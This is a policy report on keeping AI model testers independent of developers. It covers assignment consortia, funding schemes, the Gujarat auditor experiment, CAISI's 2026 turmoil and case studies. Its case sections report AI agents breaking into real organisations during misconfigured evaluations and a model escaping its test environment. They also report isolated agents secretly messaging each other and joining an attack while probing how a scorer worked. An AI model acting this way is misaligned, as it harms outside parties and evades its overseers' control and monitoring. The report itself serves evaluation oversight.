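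The cheapest safeguard is probably to use shared tools for most tests and have a second team build its own version of a few. An agency that ran 100 tests a year could have another team rebuild ten of them, at perhaps a tenth of the total cost if the tests were similar in size. Singapore's sandbox could start by asking two accredited firms to test one application separately for the same risk. At the pilot's usual rate, the second test would take another 50 to 100 hours.

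## Arguments and field experiments on who should choose and pay the tester

A second test of the same system is a useful check only if the second tester is free to report a different result. Most proposals to protect that freedom take the choice of tester, the payment or the verdict away from the developer. The best evidence that this can work comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Researchers there stopped factories from choosing and paying their own auditors, and had other engineers recheck some readings. False reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent. The same reform would be harder in AI, where honest testers often disagree and usually need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model.

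### A consortium that assigns the tests

Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, proposed a standing body that would decide who tests which model. They listed six outside testers and thought that only one, the policy research institute RAND, had a strong record of objective research. They saw several problems that testers could not solve separately:

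- Developers could shop around for the most lenient tester, and lenient testers would then win the most business.
- Testers might crowd into one subject, such as deception by models, and leave other risks uncovered.
- Testers had no common channel for sharing problems with their methods or newly discovered dangers.
- Nobody coordinated what developers should do after a test revealed a dangerous ability.

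Developers, outside testers and governments would all deal with the consortium. In the version that Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe in most detail, it would work like this:

1. A developer applies before it trains a model. The consortium looks at the planned computing power and other factors to decide whether the model needs the most cautious kind of testing.
2. The consortium divides the tests among testers that it has certified for particular risks, at prices it has fixed.
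3. Each tester writes a report and recommends approving or rejecting the model.
4. If a test reveals a new danger, the consortium alerts other developers and testers and updates its standards.

The consortium might also hide the testers' names from the developer, so that they wouldn't lose work for rejecting a model. Gruetzemacher and colleagues admit that this may be unrealistic in such a close-knit field. If only three groups could test whether a model helps with biological weapons, a developer could probably guess which of them had written a harsh report.

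A more serious objection is that members with a stake in the results would govern the consortium. Developers would help set the standards for their own models. The consortium would also limit the number of certificates for each risk, so established testers would gain if newcomers could not get one. To address this, the proposal suggests that members with a conflict of interest could belong without making decisions or writing standards. That would help, but it would also give developers less reason to join, and the consortium needs their models.

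Money raises a similar problem. Gruetzemacher and colleagues point to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, where richer states pay more but every state has one vote. Larger contributors have occasionally tried to get more influence, mostly without success. A similar rule would stop a large developer from buying votes, but the developer could still threaten to leave and withdraw its models. The NIST AI Consortium has a comparable mix of members but works on methods and does not assign tests.

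### Different testers for different risks

One arrangement may not suit every test. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the Oxford Martin School, compare four ways of getting a test built:

| Who builds the test | Main advantages | Main disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| An agency | Independence, security, access to secret information | Expensive; does little to develop other testers |
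| An agency with hired experts | Specialist knowledge under agency supervision | Expensive; takes effort to coordinate |
| Outside testers with grants | Room for experiments and for replication | Less quality control and public accountability |
| The developer | Expertise at low cost | Conflict of interest; less supervision |

The paper announces nine criteria for choosing among these options but numbers only eight in its body. Four concern the risk: the expertise it calls for, the need for secret information, the urgency of the test, and whether the organisation building the test has good reason to prevent the harm. The other four concern the method: the access it requires to the model, its cost, the technical skill it needs, and how easily an agency could verify that the finished test works.

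Officials applying the criteria would first rule out any organisation that lacked the expertise, security clearance, access or money to build the test. They would then look among the rest for one that could work quickly and was independent enough for the risk in question. If a capable organisation had a conflict of interest, they would ask whether an agency could tell if the organisation's test was faulty, and how long that would take.

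One of the paper's examples is a test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon by explaining public information. A suitable method is to measure uplift in a study with human participants. Many organisations could build this test because it requires biologists but no secret data and little access to the model. The potential harm is very large, and the ways a model might help are many and uncertain. Thurnherr and colleagues therefore recommend that agencies fund several outside testers, and perhaps also require developers to build some tests that others can verify. For a test of detailed instructions for advanced weapons, they recommend that agencies build it themselves, because it could involve secret information and very deep access to the model.

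The method requires officials to explain their choice, but it doesn't tell them how to weigh the criteria. An official who cares most about speed might choose the developer for the same test that another official, worried about independence, would give to an agency. The paper acknowledges that its framework is not detailed enough to settle every decision. The framework also covers only who builds a test, so a developer could use an agency's questions and still choose a friendly firm to run them.

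Another proposal in the paper, which addresses that gap more directly, is for an agency to negotiate access to models on behalf of outside testers. Testers would then depend less on contracts with developers, and the agency would also see the terms of those contracts. The agency would need some influence over developers, which a purely voluntary agreement may not give it.

### Separating the standard from the verdict

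Agencies can also have conflicts of interest, since officials who judge models by a standard they set have little reason to look for mistakes in it. The Federation of American Scientists objects to the NSA both setting the standard and judging models by it under Executive Order 14409, and names organisations that could check the NSA's work.

Its candidates are federally funded research and development centres, which do research mainly for a government sponsor. They include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute and a centre run by MITRE. Sponsor agreements restrict their outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies with security clearance would still make the final decision.

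These centres would be independent of developers but less independent of the government. The federation wants them designated by the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. A centre that told the NSA that the agency's threshold was badly wrong would be criticising part of the department that supplies much of the centre's work. Congress could reduce this problem by having a different department fund the assessment, though the assessors would still need security clearances.

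The federation concedes that an extra assessor would require time and money. It considers both manageable because the centres already have defence contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. But a developer gives the government at most 30 days under the order, and a week spent handing over a model would use almost a quarter of that.

### A common fund for testing

Paying testers through a fund is another way to separate them from developers. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that leading developers contribute 0.05 per cent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. It estimates that a top company would contribute about $10 million to $50 million, based on annual capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion. A contribution of $10 million would equal CAISI's annual budget.

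An independent non-profit would run the fund, which would select and pay the testers. Testers would have to change companies after a set period, and they could report attempted interference through a protected channel. Koivula and Tlaie compare the present system with the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts. Andersen ignored signs of fraud, and Enron's collapse wiped out thousands of jobs and pensions.

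The fund would stop a single developer from dismissing a tester over one bad report, but it would protect testers less against interests that all developers share. If a tester used unusually demanding tests on every developer, all of them might want the fund to drop that tester, and the fund would depend on their money. Public representatives on the board could resist this pressure, but requiring contributions by law would be safer, since companies could not threaten to withdraw them.

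### When it pays to shade a report

To shade a report is to make the result look better than the evidence supports. A tester who cares only about money gains by shading a bad result when

qV > dF,

where q is the extra chance of losing the client by reporting honestly, V is the profit the tester expects from that client in future, d is the chance that someone detects the shading, and F is the penalty if that happens, including lost accreditation and lost business with other clients. The following table uses invented figures to show how the terms interact:

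| Arrangement | q × V | d × F | Does shading pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer chooses and pays the tester | 30% × $2m = $600,000 | 5% × $5m = $250,000 | Yes |
| The same, with frequent rechecks | 30% × $2m = $600,000 | 20% × $5m = $1m | No |
| A fund assigns and pays the tester | 2% × $2m = $40,000 | 5% × $5m = $250,000 | No |
| Frequent rechecks, but the tester also sells the developer consulting | 30% × $20m = $6m | 20% × $5m = $1m | Yes |

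In the first row, shading is no longer worthwhile for the tester once the chance of detection exceeds 12 per cent. The last row shows why it is worth banning other business between tester and developer, as Illinois's new law does, even when someone rechecks the tester's work. The ban reduces V but has little effect on q, which rises with competition from lenient testers because an offended developer can switch to one of them.

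Many AI testers work for non-profits and care about more than money, so the inequality exaggerates the temptation for some of them. But V can be access to models instead of a fee. A group that takes no payment may still need the next model for its research, and it could lose access after an unwelcome report.

Shading can also be much subtler than writing down a false number. A tester might spend two days instead of two weeks trying to draw out a dangerous ability, or describe an ambiguous result as reassuring. Even an expert who reread all the logs might struggle to tell either from an honest judgement, which makes d small.

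### The field experiment in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required certain highly polluting plants to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the plant's air emissions and wastewater, and sends a report to the plant and the state pollution regulator. As safeguards, the rules already required audit teams to requalify every two years, barred audit firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and allowed the regulator to strike off auditors who filed false reports.

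The safeguards did not work well. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. At that price, auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they designed with the regulator. It covered all 473 plants that needed this kind of audit from private firms in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers put about half of the plants, chosen at random, under a new system with four parts:

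- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the rechecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

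Near the end of the second year, the engineers also visited a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare both groups of auditors with a second measurement of the same pollutants. The table gives the approximate share of readings within the legal limit, calculated from their estimates:

| System | According to auditors | According to rechecks | Difference |
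|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| New | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The new system therefore removed about four-fifths of the false reports of compliance. Under the old system, auditors often chose a number just below the limit. For airborne particles, 73 per cent of their readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the rechecks. The new system reduced the auditors' share to 39 per cent, still well above the 14 per cent found in rechecks at those plants.

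Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. They reported more pollution at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one, so the improvement did not come merely from attracting more honest firms. Better incentives changed what the same firms reported, at least in Gujarat, whereas earlier researchers had suggested that auditors who become deeply involved with their clients cannot stay impartial.

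About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than those under the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The reduction was mainly in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. This pattern makes sense because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limits. Part of the difference in average pollution came from a few extremely high readings at plants under the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1 per cent of readings, the difference fell to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had evidence that the high readings were genuine.

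The experiment cannot show how much each part of the reform contributed, because the researchers introduced the parts as a package. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when bonuses for accuracy began in the second year, which suggests that the bonuses helped. But they began for all the auditors in the new system at once, so another change at the same time could explain the rise.

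In the inequality, random assignment and central payment reduced q, rechecks increased d, and paying for accuracy raised F. Each change might have done little alone. Without rechecks, a plant could still have bribed its assigned auditor. Auditors would still have wanted a reputation for leniency if plants could choose whom to hire, even with rechecks.

Gujarat already limited how long an audit firm could stay with a plant, so the rotation that Koivula and Tlaie recommend for AI is probably not enough by itself. The researchers also paid the auditors with money they had raised for the study, so they did not test a fund that depends on contributions from the industry under audit.

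### How far the result carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors or countries. The same basic conflict of interest arises in AI whenever a developer hires its own tester. The rechecks would be the hardest part to copy.

An engineer in Gujarat could repeat an auditor's measurement at the same chimney about ten days later, using the same technology, and compare the result with a limit of 150 milligrams of particles per cubic metre. AI testers have no such settled method. In the joint reading test of Llama 3.1, the institutes' scores had a standard deviation of 4.7 points, partly because they used different prompts.

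Suppose an AI tester biases every score by 5 points, and honest results have a standard deviation of 4.7 points. The difference between the tester's score and a recheck then has a standard deviation of 4.7 × √2, or 6.6 points, so one recheck could not reveal the bias. An 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual level of statistical significance would require about 14 rechecks. A group that completes three large evaluations a year would need almost five years to reach that number, even if someone rechecked every evaluation.

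Rechecking would work better if the second team had the first team's harness, settings and full logs. That team could then rerun the test under nearly the same conditions and look for missing runs or strange grading decisions, which would catch a false score fairly quickly. Somebody would also have to review the choice of test, because these checks would not reveal that the first team had chosen an easy one.

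AI also lacks many of the legal limits that made Gujarat's pollution reports easy to interpret, where a reading was either above the limit or below it. Honest experts may disagree about how much help with a biological weapon is too much, and a lenient tester can exploit that uncertainty without changing any data.

The engineers in Gujarat could arrive unannounced, but a second tester normally needs the developer's consent to test an unreleased AI model. It is therefore much better to start second tests with released models.

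Random assignment would also be harder in AI because there are so few specialists. Forty-two audit firms took part in the first year in Gujarat, but an AI lottery would have to be held separately for each speciality, or it might send a biology test to a group that studies hacking. If only two groups were qualified to do the biology test, the developer would soon know both well, and the lottery would change little.

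Finally, the plants in Gujarat had good reason to respond to an honest report. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about 10 per cent of the plants in the study that later submitted audits. An honest report on an AI model might have no effect if the developer could ignore it.

For these reasons, the 80 per cent fall in false reports is a poor forecast for AI testing. The experiment is still strong evidence that professional auditors' reports can depend on who hires them and who checks their work. Singapore could run a small trial that assigns accredited testers at random to some applications, lets companies choose their testers for the rest, and has other firms recheck both groups.

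### What is known about AI testers

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* counts AI testers' public ties. It is the closest available substitute for a confidential survey, which would be the simplest way to find out whether testers feel pressure. The study maps 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the reports that developers publish about their models. Developers carried out 68 per cent of the evaluations internally, which leaves about 166 with some outside involvement.

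The same outside testers appeared repeatedly in different developers' reports, and some received money from developers whose models they helped to evaluate. A small set of philanthropic, corporate and government funders supplied the money, and the funding was more concentrated than chance would produce. If one large funder withdrew, several testers could face financial trouble at once. The study covers only what testers and funders disclose, and it can't show whether anyone changed a report to please a funder.

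New rules on who pays testers would do little for researchers who test models without a contract or pay. According to Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), many of them do not report the flaws they find, or tell only one developer about a flaw that affects several. The Stanford centre recommends that developers protect responsible researchers, among other measures.

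### The developers' counter-arguments

Developers argue that they know their own models best. Google DeepMind researchers suggested in 2023 that developers carry out most tests of what models can do, with little involvement from outsiders. Gruetzemacher and colleagues, who criticise this view, say it rests partly on the concern that outsiders may not understand the new components in unreleased systems well enough to test them reliably.

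Anthropic's *A new initiative for developing third-party model evaluations* offers some support for this from the company's experience. Anthropic found that few people have both the knowledge of a subject such as biology and the coding and AI skills needed to build a good test. Test builders usually had to revise an evaluation several times. When models scored highly, experts mostly realised that the test had been too weak for a high score to worry them.

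Anthropic therefore offered outside test builders money and conversations with its specialists. This could lead to better tests, but the developer would then both pay for a test and help to shape it. It would be safer for the developer's staff to explain the model and comment on early drafts while someone else chose the final questions. The developer's expertise is a good reason to consult it, but a much weaker reason to let it choose who judges the results.

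Gruetzemacher and colleagues answer that the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites even though the technology is complicated and secret. The example shows that outsiders can examine sensitive technology. But those inspectors work under international agreements, and AI testers in most countries have no comparable right of entry.

American aviation shows the danger of relying too heavily on a manufacturer's expertise. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' employees do much of the work of certifying aircraft on its behalf, because they know the designs and the agency lacks the staff to do it all. Boeing employees did this for the 737 MAX. Two of these planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after flight-control software responded to faulty sensor readings by pushing their noses down. The crashes killed 346 people. Investigators for a US House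 committee concluded in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA and that there were conflicts of interest among the employees who acted for the agency. Congress tightened the certification rules that December.

Flying became much safer during the decades in which the FAA used delegation, and one disaster does not show that delegation usually fails. But it does show that an agency needs enough experts of its own to know which parts of the manufacturer's work to check. The FAA also had the legal power to refuse to certify the aircraft. CAISI's voluntary agreements do not give it that power over an AI model, so it would have even less protection if a developer left something out.

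Developers and testers both have reasonable concerns about secrecy. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that developers want to protect their systems and testers want to protect held-out questions. Koivula and Tlaie suggest encrypted analysis and secure test environments, which could limit what each side sees. Developers can fairly insist that testers have good computer security, but an agency or a common fund could check this just as well.

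Speed is the developers' best argument in an emergency. Thurnherr and colleagues say that if a risk could soon cause harm and no adequate test exists, the quickest organisation should build one. That will often be the developer, because it already has the model. In ordinary cases, choosing a tester does not have to delay a release. A fund could pick a tester by lot and sign contracts at the start of the year, so the tester would be ready when the developer finished its model.

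## Case reports: withheld findings, funding ties and tests that went wrong

Government testers can lose their independence too. In 2026 CAISI lost two directors within about three months, and White House officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. The same year, AI models under test broke into the systems of real organisations, and outside investigators could study the best-known attack only because the developer gave them access. In an older case, OpenAI paid for a mathematics benchmark, and the late disclosure of that funding damaged trust in a score that may well have been legitimate.

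### CAISI's directors and its public reports

In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House acted when it realised he had worked there. Other accounts link the removal to the administration's feud with Anthropic. Burns would have had a conflict of interest when CAISI tested Anthropic's models, but CAISI could have kept him out of those decisions. If the feud was the real reason, the White House removed the head of a testing agency because of a quarrel with a company the agency tests.

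His successor, Chris Fall, a former adviser to the deputy commerce secretary, left in July after three months. The evidence that anyone forced him out is much weaker than for his predecessor. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) quotes an unnamed official as saying the post had been temporary from the start. Kristen Eichamer, a Commerce Department spokesperson, said that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would lead CAISI for the time being. In a letter to Commerce Secretary Lutnick, Representative Ro Khanna (2026) asked why the White House had reportedly "ousted" both men, although he also wrote that Fall had resigned.

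In May the Commerce Department took down the part of its website about CAISI's new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The removal was publicly visible, but the claim that White House officials ordered it comes from unnamed people quoted in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a June Wall Street Journal article syndicated in the Hindustan Times.

The same article is the main source for the halt to CAISI's reports. Unnamed people told the Journal that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials had asked CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while the government carried out Executive Order 14409. CAISI kept testing models internally. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston praised Cairncross and said the whole administration was working closely together, but the Journal quoted no denial from her.

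Officials may have wanted a pause until they had decided which results to classify, since a public report could tell criminals which model is best at hacking. They may also have wanted more control over evaluations, which some officials thought Cairncross and his allies were seeking. Others were upset because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI already did. OpenAI argued for preserving CAISI's power. A company might support the agency that tests it because the tests are good, or because it expects gentler treatment there than from the NSA.

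The halt was partial. On 23 July NIST published the joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 by UK AISI and CAISI. In October Scale AI published DualChem, the chemistry benchmark it had developed with CAISI, as FedScoop reported. CAISI has also kept publishing guidance on methods. On 24 November, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), it asked for public comments on a draft about measuring how much AI helps people with a task. The instruction therefore seems to have mainly affected CAISI's own reports on particular models. The Kimi K3 assessment is a single exception for a Chinese model, so it gives little indication of whether CAISI could publish an unwelcome finding about an American one.

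Even the reports on Chinese models may have become narrower. Khanna cited reporting that CAISI had stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship, although under the president's AI Action Plan it was supposed to study these and publish "as appropriate". The Kimi K3 assessment covered only hacking, while CAISI's report on an earlier Kimi model had included censorship. CAISI and its British partner said they had run only selected tests because of how K3 was hosted, so the narrow scope may have had a practical cause.

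### Questions from Congress and reporting to the White House

Members of both parties objected. The Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, on 30 June, before the August date the Associated Press gives for Congress's first questions. He argued that CAISI's public findings let companies avoid unsafe Chinese models (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Budd based his letter on "reports" of the halt, so the letter does not independently confirm the halt.

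Five Democratic senators warned on 3 August that customers who could not predict restrictions on access to AI models might switch to Chinese ones, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. The administration had made Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, and OpenAI had limited access to GPT-5.6 after talking to officials. The warning is a good argument for publishing at least the grounds for a restriction, because without them a customer can't tell whether the government acted on a serious test result, a weak one or none at all.

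On 13 August, Khanna asked for the reasons behind the removals, the deleted web page and the blocked reports, with a deadline of 1 September. He may have had little chance of a full reply. In *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (House Committee on Science, Space and Technology, 2026), Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the Commerce Department had not formally replied to any of her requests in nearly two years. Her announcement did not mention CAISI, so the department's failure to reply seems to extend well beyond AI testing.

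The White House may have begun helping to manage CAISI in the spring. In October Reuters relayed The Information's account that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre six months earlier, which would be around the time of Burns's removal. That account came from an unnamed senior Commerce official. An unnamed White House official said three CAISI officials were moved closer to the White House because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department. By 8 November, two former government officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, had told the Associated Press that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The accounts broadly agree, but some of the same people may have spoken to both outlets.

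Supporters of the move have a reasonable case. CAISI has a small budget and, in Transformer's view, the American system for vetting models has little influence on outcomes. Working with the president's advisers might bring CAISI more money and alert decision-makers to a dangerous model sooner. Critics fear officials could soften findings to please the industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, also objected that the administration was treating model safety as a security matter that needs secrecy, to the detriment of privacy and civil rights.

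Both sides could get part of what they want if CAISI reported to the White House but had a fixed duty to publish. For example, it could release a summary of each assessment within 60 days unless a named official gave a written reason for withholding it. Informal reporting is worse in this respect because outsiders cannot find out who approved or blocked a report. The evidence is that officials withheld CAISI findings, which is easier to put right later than changing them. Nobody quoted in these accounts claimed that an official had changed a finding.

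Cairncross has since lost his job. Kirsten Davies, the Defense Department's chief information officer, will succeed him, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, which also cites an unnamed person as saying that President Trump thought Cairncross lacked the credentials for the post. His departure does not by itself end the halt. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that his former office refused to hand over key documents on the voluntary testing framework, despite a September agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them. Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027 and their committee chairs will then be able to issue subpoenas, so more of this story may come out under oath.

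### Cyber tests that reached real organisations

In a cyber evaluation, an AI agent normally attacks a simulated network that the tester has set up to contain the attack. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during its own misconfigured evaluations, which dated back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model. Harmful software that Mythos 5 released during one test ran on 15 systems.

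The public therefore learned of the earliest test at least three months after it took place. *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) describes a shorter delay in the attack on Hugging Face, where several days passed before anyone identified an OpenAI model as responsible. During such a delay, a victim cannot know whether the attack comes from criminals or from a test that someone could stop with a phone call. Banks, a Republican, asked Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about federal oversight of unreleased models.

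Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September it disclosed a fourth hacking incident. Stopping the tests protected other organisations from further accidents, but it interrupted the gathering of outside evidence about how well the models can hack. A developer that released a model during such a halt would have to rely more on its own tests.

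An outside tester can also lose control of a model. Khanna's letter cites security researchers who found that Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment in August and reached the open internet while a third party was testing its performance. One of them blamed the model's tendency to pursue a goal by any means and its lack of safeguards. That may be right, but a tester has to expect such behaviour from a model whose abilities are still unknown, and build the test environment to contain it.

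"Misconfigured" describes the fault but not who was responsible for it. Several parties may set up a test together, with a contractor writing the tasks, the developer supplying the model, and a hosting company running the computers. Each may assume that another has checked the boundary between the test and the internet. A contract could prevent this by naming one person who must confirm the boundary before every run and one who can stop the test at any hour.

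The voluntary practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published in October partly address this. They place most duties on the "operator" of the agents, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Operators should restrict the agents' access to what the task requires, monitor them for actions outside the agreed scope, and have a policy for shutting them down. After an incident, they should keep the evidence that investigators will need. They should start or resume a test only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk.

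The practices centre on "control incidents", in which agents act without instruction, and this definition may exclude some configuration errors. For example, a tester might mean to target a simulated company but enter a real company's address. The agent would arguably be following instructions when it attacked, but the real company would suffer the same harm as from an uninstructed attack. Developers who count only control incidents could leave such accidents out of their figures.

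ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* adds that a task group of the NIST AI Consortium commented on the guidance. The consortium's members include OpenAI and Anthropic. Their experience with incidents is useful, but companies that help write the rules for their own tests have an interest in keeping those rules lenient.

### When several developers use one supplier

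Few firms can build realistic hacking tests, so AI developers often use the same firms. For example, the security company Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, had worked on published cyber evaluations for both Anthropic and OpenAI by 2025.

Sharing a supplier can make accidents less frequent but more widespread. Suppose five developers each use a different tester, and each tester has a 4 per cent chance of making a serious configuration error in a given year. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one developer has an accident is 1 − 0.96⁵, or about 18 per cent, and the chance that all five do is about one in ten million. If all five use one supplier and one template, with the same 4 per cent chance of a serious error, the chance of any accident falls to 4 per cent, but an accident affects all five. Under either arrangement, an average of 0.2 developers a year have an accident.

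The shared supplier is still a greater concern for anyone who relies on the results. If it suspends work after an accident, five developers lose their outside tests at once and may need months to find a replacement. A fault that changes scores without causing an accident may be harder to notice, because the five sets of results will look consistent.

One advantage of a supplier with several clients is that it can fix a fault for all of them as soon as one reports it. Confidentiality clauses could stop the supplier from telling one developer what happened at another, so contracts should exempt safety faults from these clauses. A consortium like the one Gruetzemacher and colleagues proposed could pass on the warning without naming the client.

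### OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath

Epoch AI presented FrontierMath in November 2024 as a set of new, unpublished problems that would take expert mathematicians hours or days to solve. More than 60 mathematicians contributed. At the time, the best models solved under 2 per cent of the problems. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved over 25 per cent. The same day, Epoch revised its paper to thank OpenAI for supporting the benchmark. Earlier versions had not mentioned that support.

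Many readers noticed the connection only in January 2025, after an anonymous post on the forum LessWrong. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, then acknowledged that OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions. He said Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until about the time of o3's launch, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for permission to tell its contributors. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the material.

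The mathematicians who contributed had particular reason to complain, because they thought they were giving their expertise to a neutral test. Carina Hong, then a doctoral student at Stanford, said six of them had told her they did not know that OpenAI would have exclusive access, and that most were unsure whether they would have taken part if they had known. Even if Epoch could not name the sponsor, it could have told them that one existed and would see the problems.

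OpenAI could have gained an advantage on FrontierMath without breaking its promise not to train on the problems. A company that can see a test may use it to choose between versions of a model or to decide which mathematical skills to work on next. Over time, this could raise the model's FrontierMath score more than its general ability. No public evidence shows that OpenAI did this. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, thought the o3 score was legitimate but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had done its own evaluation.

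When Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10 per cent, compared with the 25 per cent OpenAI had reported in December. OpenAI's December chart had also included a lower score, close to Epoch's, from a run with less computing power, though some commentators took Epoch's result as proof that OpenAI had exaggerated. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have got its higher score by using a better harness, more computing power or a different subset of problems. The released model also differed from the one demonstrated in December. The difference in scores is therefore weak evidence about the effect of OpenAI's access.

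To remedy this, Epoch disclosed the terms and withheld some of the solutions. It explained that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned, but would receive only the statements, not the solutions, for 50 of them. Epoch can compare a model's score on these 50 with its score on the other 250. A much higher score on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has would be a sign of contamination.

The comparison can detect only a large effect. If a model's true score is 25 per cent on both sets, the standard error of the difference is

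√(0.25 × 0.75 × (1/50 + 1/250)),

or about 6.7 percentage points. The model would have to score about 13 points higher on the open problems before chance became an unlikely explanation at the usual 95 per cent level. Keeping back 150 problems instead would reduce the standard error to 5 points. And since OpenAI has the statements of all the problems, it could in principle pay mathematicians to solve the 50.

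Disclosure lets readers give a result less weight, though the conflict of interest remains. It also cost less than the alternatives. Hundreds of original research-level problems are expensive to write, and without OpenAI's money FrontierMath might have been much smaller or might not have existed. A better contract would have let Epoch name its sponsor from the first day and keep a larger set of problems to itself. Epoch later found faulty problems in the benchmark, but a neutral sponsor would not have prevented those mistakes.

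### The outside investigations of the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, between 11 and 13 July 2026, during a cyber evaluation. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found, on 20 July, that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI then let in outside investigators from METR and from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control.

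METR reported that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It judged that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

The counts of agents and messages are more reliable than the judgement about what the agents were trying to do. A second team could check the counts against the same logs. The judgement depends on how the investigators interpreted the agents' written reasoning, which may not fully explain their actions. Two careful readers could disagree about it, much as the human graders did in the joint exercises.

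The investigators were limited mainly by time. Even if all three had spent eight hours a day reading during their six days at OpenAI, they would have had about seven seconds for each message or file, so they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents.

A random sample is a good alternative for estimating how common something is, but a poor one for finding a few crucial messages. If 70 of 70,000 messages were of a certain kind, a random sample of 1,000 would have about a 37 per cent chance of including none of them. AI agents can search all 70,000, but they may overlook something that nobody told them to look for.

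OpenAI controlled the offices, the logs and the staff, and no law gave METR or Redwood a right to enter. METR, Redwood and OpenAI published their reports on the same day, 26 August, which suggests that they coordinated the release but does not show that OpenAI edited METR's or Redwood's findings. METR's figures were embarrassing for OpenAI, so the company evidently did not keep all the bad news out, but readers cannot tell from the published findings whether something worse was missing.

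The investigators may also have wanted to keep their access to later models. OpenAI chose METR for one of its pilots in November, which could mean that being frank did not harm METR, or that OpenAI found the August report acceptable.

Hugging Face's own records of what reached its systems could provide a partial check on OpenAI's logs. If the times and damage in both sets of records matched, an investigator could be fairly confident that this part of the logs was complete. But Hugging Face would have had no record of messages between the agents that stayed inside OpenAI, so its records couldn't be used to check those.

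### Why cases cannot give a failure rate

The public learns of a failure only if someone detects and discloses it. Suppose evaluators run 1,000 tests and 20 go seriously wrong. If they notice half of these failures and disclose half of those they notice, the public hears of five. But the public would also hear of five if there were only five failures and all were disclosed, or if there were 100 and one in 20 came to light. Estimating a failure rate from public cases requires knowing how likely failures are to be detected and disclosed, as well as the total number of tests, which is often unknown.

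Comparing developers by their known incidents would be harmful if it penalized those that look hardest for faults. Anthropic disclosed three break-ins in July, but another company with the same problem and poorer logs might have disclosed none.

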